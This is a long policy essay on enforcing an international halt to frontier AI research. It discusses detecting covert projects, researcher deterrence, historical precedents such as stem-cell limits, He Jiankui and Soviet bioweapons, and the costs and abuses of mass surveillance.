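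Automation makes this harder, as the last column of the table suggests. But scientists are only some of the people who know about a secret project. Builders, electricians and the drivers who deliver the chips may not understand what they are working on, but any of them could help an inspector find the building.

### Intelligence agencies

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the main advantage of intelligence is that spies can look for a project without the permission of the state hiding it. The paper treats intelligence as a separate layer of verification, alongside whistleblowers and interviews, and rates the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Intelligence agencies also tend to keep their methods secret, so outsiders can't easily judge how small a data centre they could find.

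Intercepting communications may reveal less than expected because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, most of the data traffic in a training run stays inside the cluster, where outsiders cannot observe it. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are not much use for searching a country. An agency would probably learn more from purchasing records, hacking the organisations involved, or an insider.

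*Espionage in Our AI Future (2026)*, an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more valuable. As technical spying becomes cheaper and fabricated material more common, agencies will need people whose reliability they have tested over time. Fabricated evidence seems a sensible worry under a treaty too, because a fake photograph of a secret data centre could start a crisis between two nuclear powers.

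The AI Futures Project would like to speed up work on lie detectors and on AI auditors that can check a company's records without exposing its secrets. In its scenario, confidence by 2040 that no covert project exists depends on such tools. A reliable lie detector would make secret projects much easier to find, because inspectors could ask a few senior officials, but past attempts give little reason to count on one. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) described a review by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, which found most new methods of detecting deception unproven and none mature.

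Intelligence agencies could start preparing now. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that they develop ways of monitoring AI compute that don't depend on other countries' cooperation. If agencies locate chips before a treaty, a country can't leave those chips out of its declaration unnoticed. Data centres are also easier to watch before their owners think of hiding them.

An agency that finds undeclared chips or a secret project still has to persuade other governments. It may have only a single source, whose life would be in danger if the evidence became public. Agencies usually get around this by passing on the location and asking for an inspection, so that inspectors can see for themselves. The MIRI draft allows such challenge inspections, but only if its Executive Council approves them by consensus. Unless the negotiators change that rule, the United States or China could block an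 inspection of its own secret site.

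## How researchers would respond to a ban

The number of secret projects inspectors would have to find depends partly on how many researchers would want to join one. Most researchers would probably stop restricted work once it became a crime. Others would switch to permitted topics or move to a country without a ban, and a few might carry on in secret.

Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level because of the threat of prison, the stigma of doing the work, and the loss of investment. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people expect governments to enforce the ban. Another guess from MIRI is that algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped. Both numbers are gut estimates that aren't based on data.

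The two guesses are at least compatible. If progress scales with the square root of effort, as assumed earlier, a tenth of the effort would leave about a third of the progress, and a hundredth would leave a tenth. Efficiency that now triples every year would still grow about 32-fold in ten years with a tenth of the effort, but only threefold with a hundredth. So even if Scher's range is right, it includes both a ban that works fairly well and one that allows substantial progress.

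The guess about the top 500 also implies that a ban's success depends more on which researchers stop than on how many. Those 500 people are a tenth of the technical staff at the leading companies, yet MIRI credits them with about two-thirds of the progress. Even if nearly everyone else quit, a ban could still fail if a secret project hired many of the 500.

### Getting caught matters more than the sentence

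Scher cites a 2013 review of deterrence research by the criminologist Daniel Nagin to support his claim that people usually obey such laws. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarises that review for American policymakers and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the punishment does. In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin discusses five studies that he finds convincing.

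In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short jail term strongly motivated people to pay overdue fines. Lengthening long sentences achieved much less. Under a California law, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions were arrested about 20 per cent less often than similar people with one, but the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed at 18, when punishments rise sharply. In a national survey, young men expected a higher risk of jail once they reached adult age, but there was no convincing evidence that they changed their behaviour.

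Nagin thinks part of the explanation is that people who are arrested lose standing with family, friends and employers, whatever sentence follows. AI researchers have a lot of standing to lose, and many very well-paid jobs. A moderate penalty would therefore probably deter most of them if they expected to suffer it. The 20-year maximum in the Sanders and Casar bill may not deter many more of them than a five-year maximum would.

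Tyler (2025) also ranks the likelihood of punishment first, then its speed, then its severity. Punishment under a research ban might be slow, since inspectors could take years to discover a secret project.

The chance of getting caught would also vary widely. Staff at a declared company, working among auditors and monitoring software, would have good reason to expect discovery, while twenty people with a hidden server would not. Even on the most favourable assumption in the earlier calculation, there was only a 10 per cent chance that one of twenty people would report the project within five years. Longer prison sentences would do little to make up for such a low risk. Most of this research concerns ordinary crime, so it may be a poor guide to people who believe they are about to make history. Researchers in a secret state programme would face no threat of prosecution, because the government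 would be their employer.

Companies should be easier to deter than individuals. They need investors and banks, and spending on large experiments would show up in their accounts. They would also risk their legal business in existing models.

### When the United States limited stem-cell funding

Governments have restricted promising research before, though seldom as severely as a ban would. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed. This was much milder than a ban, because they could still work on new lines with private or state money.

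Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the limits' effect by counting later papers that cited 16 key publications. They compared American output with output elsewhere, and used RNA interference, an equally new field that the limits did not affect, to estimate what would have happened without the limits. American output was 59 per cent lower than expected in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 they could no longer detect a difference.

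Output had already halved in 2001, before the new rules could have had much effect on published papers. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the new president's policy may have put scientists off. Serious negotiations over an AI treaty might likewise persuade some researchers and investors to leave the field early, although others might hurry to finish their work.

The recovery came mostly from scientists who could find other money or foreign partners. Output recovered almost completely at the top 25 American universities but only partly at other institutions. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work physically separate from anything federally funded. Even well-known scientists found this a burden. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting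 his effort in the field because it took time and resources from other work.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on total American output. Between 1999 and 2010, the United States produced 34 per cent of the papers on these cells, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference. This result and the earlier one are more compatible than they seem, because Vakili and colleagues also saw an early lag. They counted only 42 papers in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough, out of 1,847 by 2010, so even a steep fall in those years would hardly change the total.

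American states provided $250 million for stem-cell research in 2007 alone, and the research became concentrated in the states that paid for it, especially California and Massachusetts. American scientists studying human embryonic stem cells worked with colleagues in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive countries. In other stem-cell research and in research on RNA interference, the ratio was only 1.5.

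The restrictive countries, which included Germany, France, Italy and Japan, are a closer comparison with an AI ban because most of them made this research illegal.

| Where the authors worked | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |

The restrictive countries' share of papers on embryonic stem cells was about 60 per cent smaller than their share of other stem-cell research. Some of that gap may reflect public attitudes rather than the law. Scientists in permissive countries took up much of the work. In interviews that Vakili and colleagues cite, people in China, India and Brazil described other countries' reluctance as an opportunity.

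A ban in one country would therefore probably move a good deal of AI research abroad, as Vinge predicted. A worldwide ban would close most of these routes. An American scientist could not take the work to Britain or find a donor in California if it were a crime in both places. The scientist would have to move to a country outside the treaty.

Researchers could still change topic. Furman and colleagues avoided using other stem-cell research as their main comparison because scientists could easily move into it from the restricted field, and many laboratories already worked in both. An AI researcher could move from general-purpose models to medical imaging in the same way. Being able to keep a career and publish would give researchers a reason to comply. But they would also keep their skills in practice, and some would be doing work close to what was restricted.

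### A scientist who went ahead anyway

In November 2018 the world learned that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited the genes of human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. Chinese rules arguably prohibited the experiment, and many scientists considered it unethical.

*The untold story of the 'circle of trust' behind the world's first gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2019) reports that a publicist for He Jiankui later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known about or suspected the experiment. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, told He Jiankui that he was risking the child's health and asked him to stop sending news. Stephen Quake, who had once supervised him at Stanford, advised against the experiment but congratulated him on the pregnancy. A business consultant looked for investors in a possible company, which He Jiankui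 considered basing in China or in Thailand, where the rules might be friendlier. The story broke when a reporter found descriptions of the project that He Jiankui had posted in an official clinical trials registry.

A Chinese court punished He Jiankui fairly quickly. He received three years in prison, a fine of about $425,000 and a lifetime ban from reproductive medicine, according to MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison for CRISPR babies*. South China Morning Post's *China's gene-editing 'Frankenstein' jailed for three years in modified baby case* reports that the court found he had forged documents to pass an ethics review and deceived the doctors who implanted the embryos. Two collaborators received shorter sentences, one of them suspended.

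By January 2026, He Jiankui was out of prison and editing genes again in a Beijing laboratory. He said that he worked only on mice, and the authorities had taken his passport. He also claimed that demand was growing for researchers willing to cross boundaries, according to Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, a Bulgarian report on his interview with The New York Times.

The embryo-editing case can support both advocates and sceptics of a research ban. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely said in the Financial Times' *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026) that hundreds or even thousands of scientists could have done the experiment if they had the money and were stupid enough. Nearly all of them held back, which fits the expectation that most researchers would obey a ban. But one small team did it anyway, and dozens of respectable people failed to stop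 them. The case is weaker evidence that a small team could defeat a ban on AI research, because the tools for editing an embryo already existed, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence, and doing so might take far more people and equipment.

### A pause that scientists chose

Researchers can also stop risky work without the threat of prison. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists to pause some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss how the experiments could resume safely.

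The pause on recombinant DNA research was easier to ask for than an AI halt. It lasted about seven months, and a meeting to review it was already planned. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, it covered only two types of experiment, those that gave bacteria new resistance genes and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can copy. Scientists could do other research in the meantime. Commercial interest was only beginning, and Stanford University filed for a patent on the basic techniques during the pause.

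The two American cases also differ in who wanted the restriction. Biologists proposed the 1974 pause, while politicians imposed the stem-cell limits on a field that largely opposed them. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a restriction most when their field is exciting, other funding is available and they disagree with the reasons for the rule. AI research meets the first condition. A criminal ban would remove most of the legal funding, but it could not make researchers agree with the reasons for it, and they are already divided over how dangerous AI is. Governments might get more compliance by persuading leading researchers to support a halt than by lengthening the sentences for breaking it.

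### What secrecy would cost a research group

A secret group would have trouble hiring. It could not advertise, and everyone it approached might go to the police. Suppose it wants twenty members, one in ten people it approaches agrees to join, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. It would have to approach about 200 people, and the chance that at least one reported it would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Asking only close friends would be safer, but few people have twenty friends who are experts in training large models. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a covert project. Researchers who knew about these would find it hard to trust a genuine offer.

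Members would also get less criticism. Other scientists normally find mistakes in a paper, try to repeat the results and sometimes point out a better approach. He Jiankui heard objections in private, but people who had learned of the project in confidence had little power over it. His report was still unpublished more than a year after the twins' birth, and MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) describes the ethical problem it posed for journals. A group that never publishes avoids that problem but has to find all its own mistakes.

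Losing shared results might slow a secret group even more. A researcher at a leading company today benefits from the work of thousands of others, including many at rival firms, and a secret group would lose nearly all of that help. As a rough illustration, suppose 5,000 people now make the methods three times as efficient every year, and a secret group has researchers of average ability and no outside help.

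| People in the group | Time to double efficiency if progress is proportional to effort | Time if progress rises with the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 158 years | 10 years |
| 100 | 32 years | 4.5 years |
| 500 | 6 years | 2 years |

The last column is probably closer to the truth, because researchers in a large field duplicate much of each other's work. Even so, a group of twenty would need a decade to make a gain that the whole field now makes in under eight months.

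The group might do better than the table suggests if its members were exceptional, as the guess about the top 500 suggests they could be. It might do worse because it would have few chips for testing promising ideas at scale. AI agents could change the estimate most, by doing work that would otherwise require more recruits. The table is therefore a better guide to a group using today's tools than to one with a capable automated researcher.

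### Would a ban leave only the reckless?

A common objection to a ban is that only careful people would obey it. Cathy Tie, who is starting a company to edit human embryos and was once married to He Jiankui, makes this argument about her own field. She says in *Бившата жена на създателя на първите ГМО бебета започва бизнес с редакция*, a Bulgarian news report from Dir.bg, that blocking research only encourages bad research and that the solution is to do research openly. She has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but her argument is still worth answering.

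Suppose that 100 of 5,000 researchers are reckless, and that a ban stops 99 per cent of the careful ones but only half of the reckless ones. That would leave 49 careful researchers and 50 reckless ones. In line with the objection, the reckless share would rise from 2 per cent to about half, but the number of reckless researchers would fall from 100 to 50. The remaining reckless researchers would also have lost thousands of colleagues whose papers they used to read.

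A ban could make the world less safe if careful developers could build superintelligence safely, because it would remove the people most likely to build it first and do it well. But if nobody yet knows how to build it safely, as MIRI believes, having careful people in the lead is much less reassuring. A small group making slow progress would then be better than a large field making fast progress, even if the small group were more reckless.

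He Jiankui's case gives the objection some support. According to the Financial Times, Greely considers him unqualified for the work, with no expertise in human reproduction, genetics or genome editing. He carried out the experiment anyway. A careless AI researcher would face a much higher technical barrier today, but the barrier would fall if better methods let small groups train dangerous models. The reply that isolated groups move slowly is therefore strongest soon after a ban begins and gets weaker if the ban lasts for decades and the leaks add up.

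### Could a drug cartel do it?

In an online discussion of MIRI's draft, one commenter asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. The commenter argued that cartels have plenty of money and already take an interest in unusual technology and weapons, and that governments have failed to defeat them. The commenter added that cartels could buy the chips a ban had made useless, and that a surprising number of AI researchers might be willing to join them.

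A member of MIRI's team agreed that the problem was real but disputed both assumptions, arguing that the draft would still let owners use monitored chips to run existing models, so the chips would have a legal market. Governments would crack down on smuggling as they do with materials for weapons of mass destruction. Few people have the know-how to build frontier AI. Some of them might defect, but social and ideological pressure would discourage them, and governments could disrupt recruitment as they do with terrorist groups.

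Money would probably not be the main obstacle. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, and twenty senior researchers at $3 million each would add $60 million a year. A rich criminal organisation might be able to afford that, and private traders have already smuggled large numbers of chips into China. A legal market would keep chips more expensive, but people could still steal or divert them.

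Recruitment looks harder, because a cartel would be asking people with good legal careers to work for violent criminals, possibly for years, with no safe way to leave. Most could earn a comfortable living in permitted research instead. Neither the commenter nor the MIRI reply gave evidence for how many researchers would defect, but while legal jobs remain available, the incentives favour MIRI's view that few would. The incentives would favour that view less if a halt left many specialists unemployed, or if a cartel could copy an AI capable of doing the research instead of hiring people.

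## Surveillance of whole populations and its abuse

Inspectors who knew of every laboratory and large data centre could still miss a few people working at home. This hardly matters while frontier AI takes thousands of chips. But if AGI could run on modest hardware, as a minority think, governments could no longer rely on watching known experts or looking for big buildings, and would have to either watch everyone or accept the danger.

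### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

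Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but physicists learned that only by doing the research. In the imaginary world, a ban on nuclear physics would fail because the banned physicists would try to guess the secret and physicists in other countries would discover it independently. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, about 8,000 people would want to do so.

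Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features. States can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens. No world body can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

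He considers changing each of these, as well as stopping technological development altogether. He rejects a general stop as unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours limiting particularly dangerous work, such as research on enriching uranium with lasers.

Changing people's motives would help surprisingly little. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many it would take to cause devastation. Suppose the number needed is between one and 100,000, and is equally likely to fall in each of the five factors of ten (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on). Halving the destroyers then prevents devastation only if the number needed is between half the present total and the full total. That range covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a factor of ten, so the chance of devastation falls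 by 0.3 ÷ 5, or 6 percentage points.

That leaves policing and global governance. The policing has to be preventive because the threat of punishment doesn't deter someone willing to die. It has to be worldwide because a state that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps to protect their privacy, would give attackers a refuge. Bostrom notes that a single superpower strong enough to impose the system on everyone else would satisfy his hypothesis.

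This argument only partly applies to AI. The bomber in the example wants to destroy a city, while somebody building AGI at home might hope to get rich or cure a disease, so far more than one person in a million might want to try. But people who want to live and prosper are easier to deter or persuade, which makes the case for watching everyone weaker than it is for bombs. Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligence as a problem of the incentives facing powerful actors, and he thinks better domestic surveillance could just as easily make such problems worse.

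Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often misread him, and says he calls mass surveillance necessary only if one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions. His claim is conditional, but it covers more than pandemics. He argues that a general defence against any technology that made mass destruction easy would require worldwide surveillance in real time. He doesn't say whether the benefits of such surveillance would outweigh its costs overall, but Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighs them and concludes that it is not a good idea as things stand.

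### A camera round every neck

Bostrom illustrates such a system with a hypothetical "freedom tag", whose name he chose for its Orwellian sound. Everybody wears the tag around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. It sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an official reviews the recording and can question the wearer, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors monitor them, which includes most buildings. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation requires them.

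Bostrom says that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world output, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. He thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. But the $140 only illustrates what would be affordable, and he doesn't break it down into cameras, computing and staff.

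Staff could be the expensive part. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year and an official needed ten minutes to clear each case, the system would need about 670,000 officials working 2,000 hours a year. If it wrongly flagged each person once a week, it would need 35 million, and paying each of them $32,000 a year would use up the whole $1.1 trillion.

A cheaper version would tag only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". At Bostrom's price, tagging the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would cost under $10 million a year. But the list would omit unknown amateurs, who are the main reason for considering mass surveillance.

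### What the watchers would recognise

Bostrom acknowledges that prevention depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from harmless activity. Encryption would not hide much from a camera pointed at the screen. But AI research looks much like the daily work of millions of other people, because it consists largely of reading, typing and waiting for a program to finish.

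Software could probably learn to spot a familiar training program. But the discovery that makes AGI possible on a home computer would be unfamiliar, and the software would have to recognize from a few pages of new code that training now needed far less computing power. A system able to do that could probably do some of the forbidden research itself. Running it on billions of video feeds would also take a huge number of chips, which the same governments would be trying to limit.

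In Bostrom's bomb story, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade his colleagues not to publish related work. He had to explain the danger to convince them, and each explanation spread the idea further. Officials watching for forbidden AI research would have a similar problem, because they would need a list of dangerous methods to look for. That list would be valuable to anyone who wanted to use the methods, and the archive of flagged discoveries would be even more valuable.

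Mass surveillance would be much better at catching people who copied a known recipe than at stopping the first person to find it. Catching copiers would still be useful if the discoverer reported the recipe or the police intervened before it spread, but it falls well short of the near-perfect prevention that Bostrom's argument requires.

### Who watches the state

Mass surveillance would do nothing about covert state projects, the violators Scher considers hardest to catch, because a government would not use its own cameras to expose its own secret AI project. It might even protect such projects, since an engineer who wanted to tell a foreign government about a hidden data centre would be wearing a tag that the engineer's own government monitors. Giving foreign inspectors access to the recordings might help, but it would also let a rival power observe the private lives of every general and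 minister.

Individual officials would be tempted to misuse the system too. Garfinkel (2018), in *The future of surveillance*, reports that staff at the US National Security Agency looked up information on partners and former partners often enough to have a word for it, "LoveInt". Bostrom's tags come with software and supervisors that monitor officials for such abuse. These checks can catch individual abusers, but they are little help when the government itself changes the system's purpose. During the Second World War, American officials used census data to identify Japanese Americans for internment, although people had filled in the census for other reasons.

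Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect a despotic government from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs on everyone. People who knew that their every word was recorded might become bland and cautious, which would be bad for science as well as politics. And if the wrong ideology or interest group captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that people could live differently.

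One compromise would be to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits it is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. He quotes a warning by Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. Even if the police followed that rule for years, the cameras would still be there, hard to remove and available to a worse government. Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one built in a panic. It might, but governments could also expand the careful system in a panic.

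A more radical idea is to remove everybody's privacy, including the government's. The forum post *Petapixel cameras won’t exist soon* (2026) considers a world in which everyone is on a public livestream all day, partly to enforce an AI pause. The post points out that ordinary people currently depend on governments to tell them what is happening inside chip factories and computing clusters. Public cameras there would make a secret state project much harder to run. But livestreaming every researcher would broadcast any dangerous discovery to the whole world, so public cameras are much better suited to monitoring facilities than to monitoring people.

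### The risk of permanent tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks measures against catastrophe could themselves cause one. In a chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He was especially worried that "overblown doomsday worries" would become the rationale for world government.

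Caplan starts from the short lives of past totalitarian regimes. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese governments became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he attributes part of this to succession. To last, a regime needs a new generation of leaders who believe in it. While freer countries exist, it has to let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall behind, and what they learn undermines their belief. A world government would have no freer rivals, so this pressure for change would disappear.

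People under a global surveillance regime would also have nowhere to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that people can now escape bad policies by moving abroad, which a world government would prevent.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is less pessimistic. It puts the chance of a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia at below 1 per cent, by what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Such a regime would have to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and none has come close. But the article agrees that technology could make all this easier. Surveillance could make resistance almost impossible to organise, and better lie detectors, which some people want for catching secret AI projects, could also identify dissidents. An advanced AI system could solve the problem of succession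 by pursuing a dictator's goals long after the dictator had died.

That last possibility complicates Caplan's warning, because a halt to AI development would delay one of the technologies most useful to a permanent dictatorship, even if enforcing the halt made dictatorship easier in other ways. But existing AI, which is already good at searching video and text, would remain available for surveillance.

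The MIRI draft treaty gives the United States and China a veto each, so both would survive as rivals with different political systems, not under a world government. Caplan's argument applies much more strongly to Bostrom's complete solution, in which a global authority makes every state monitor its citizens, than to an agreement to count chips.

Caplan also thinks governments underrate inaction. He says that many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century gradually grew rich, while some that waged total war on it starved. This is a fair warning about political crusades, but a country that did nothing about poverty could change course later, which is impossible after extinction. His advice also reflects how little he feared AI. Of the threats in the book containing his chapter, only nuclear war made him hesitate, and he told readers who now feared totalitarianism that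 they were taking him too seriously.

Whether mass surveillance is worth its risks depends on how much danger it would remove. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI built by people at home, and surveillance would cut that to 1 per cent. If surveillance also raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 1 to 3 per cent, it would do more harm than good, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of catastrophe were 20 per cent and surveillance still halved it, the 10-point reduction would outweigh the added risk of tyranny.

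The 10 or 20 per cent risks that AI experts often quote are too broad for this calculation because they cover AI from any source, including big companies, which inspectors can watch without monitoring everyone else. The relevant risk is probably much smaller, unless small groups become able to build dangerous AI.

### Watching things instead of people

*Surveil things, not people* (Christiano, 2018) starts from a fear much like Bostrom's, that one person's share of the world's resources might some day be enough to destroy the world easily. Christiano thinks society would have to change significantly to cope. He suggests monitoring dangerous objects instead of watching everyone.

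Bostrom gives an example of this from biology. Governments could allow only a few closely monitored companies to own machines that make DNA, and those companies would make DNA for customers. Chip tracking applies the same principle to AI. An inspector can confirm that a rack of chips is where its owner says it is without learning anything about the owner's friends, politics or health.

The approach works as long as the dangerous object is rare and has few other uses. A commenter on *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* argues that watching only data centres would fail if people learned to train models over the internet, and therefore expects surveillance to become more invasive. MIRI's simulation suggests that a network large enough to train a frontier model would still be hard to hide. Better algorithms are the greater worry, because they could make a single home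 computer worth monitoring. Monitoring things would then be mostly the same as monitoring people, who keep their letters, photographs and medical records on their computers. A government that monitored every computer would learn nearly as much as it would from a freedom tag.

Computers might instead enforce the rules themselves and report nothing. One of Scher's 28 measures would restrict AI chips to running approved models, which would protect privacy much better than sending inspectors a log of everything a chip did. But copy protection on films and software, the closest precedent, has a poor record. The restriction would also have to be built into chips before people bought them, and billions of existing devices don't have it.

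### Safeguards for privacy and science

Most of Scher's measures concern people and organisations especially able to do restricted research, and he doesn't propose watching whole populations. He warns, though, that governments could misuse the measures for political repression or excessive surveillance. For instance, an official might declare a troublesome academic "high-risk" to read her messages. Scher also fears that well-meaning inspectors could suppress legitimate research by applying the rules badly, and that the monitoring could leak secrets. A database of every leading laboratory's code would be an obvious target for spies. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, which is another reason to try them first.

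Several safeguards could limit the damage, but most of them exist only for simpler tasks.

| Safeguard | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening that reveals only violations | Software that checks code for bugs and security flaws | Reliable screening for restricted AI research |
| Searches of encrypted records | A tax-fraud search reportedly used in Estonia by 2018 | Searches for covert AI projects |
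| Judicial warrants | Warrants from national courts | Warrants from an international judge accepted by the host country |
| Inspections at short notice | A right under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so far never used | A similar right for AI |
| Consent from several independent parties before anyone sees data | Joint controls in some organisations | A surveillance network that cannot operate without it |
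| Time limits | Expiry dates in some national surveillance laws | Expiry dates for surveillance under an AI treaty |

Scher's automated code review would use this kind of screening, which Garfinkel compares to a bomb-sniffing dog. If police open a bag only when the dog barks, people without bombs keep their privacy, as long as the dog is accurate.

Cryptography can keep the records hidden even from the computer doing the search. Suppose the police want to know whose phones were near all three banks that were robbed. They would normally collect tens of thousands of people's records from the nearby phone masts. With a method published in 2014, they could get only the names that appear in all three sets. Garfinkel also describes 2016 work by Joshua Kroll showing that an agency can often prove it is following an approved procedure without publishing details that might help people evade it.

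These techniques are most useful when the question is precise, such as which names appear in all three lists. Whether a piece of code is an important advance in AI often has no definite answer. Cryptography could hide the code from inspectors while software judged it, but wouldn't improve the judgement. A scientist wrongly flagged by the software would also need to see the reasons and appeal to somebody independent, but officials would be reluctant to give reasons that revealed a dangerous method.

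Warrants protect people better because an investigator has to show grounds for suspicion before searching. That requirement is incompatible with watching everyone continuously. A judge could still control who may look at the recordings, but the government would already have them. Scher suggests a judge on an international panel could approve searches, to prevent both lax policing by the host country and overreach by foreign authorities. He would combine this with short notice, so local officials had less time to warn suspects.

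Scher's paper doesn't discuss time limits on surveillance, and past experience with them is discouraging. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An AI halt might last for decades, and legislators who believed in the danger would be under pressure to renew the surveillance each time it was due to expire. It would be easier to limit how long officials could keep the recordings. Deleting recordings of unflagged people after a few weeks would protect much of their privacy, but investigators who learned of a violation years later would have less evidence.

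## Secret weapons programmes under earlier treaties

A government could give its citizens strong privacy protections and still run a secret AI project. Several governments have run secret programmes for weapons they had promised to give up, some for well over a decade. These programmes are the best available evidence on how long a covert AI project might stay hidden and what would expose it.

### The Soviet biological programme

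The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The original British draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, adds that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing. The programme became illegal when the treaty took effect in March 1975.

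The Soviet biological weapons programme eventually had 40 to 50 research and production sites and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that at the programme's height at least 50,000 people worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, and another 15,000 at military sites. Biopreparat also made medical products, but civilian work was never much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of its sites.

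Western governments missed nearly all of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and Western agencies then closed intelligence desks and moved their experts to other work. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Davis reports that a senior British official called the threat of biological weapons nebulous that year, despite the leak. Western governments began to learn the programme's real size only in 1989, when the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain.

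The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for some time after it was exposed. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to close it, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised access to the military sites, but his negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Russian government has since returned to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme, and that the military institutes remain closed to outsiders.

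The Soviet Union violated the treaty partly because many of its officials didn't believe the Americans had stopped. In 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued in secret. The FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to plant false hints that it did, until other officials found out and stopped them in 1971. Leitenberg found no evidence on whether the hints affected Soviet policy. Soviet spies never found an American programme, but this evidently reassured nobody. A country that really stopped its AI research could have the same difficulty convincing a suspicious rival.

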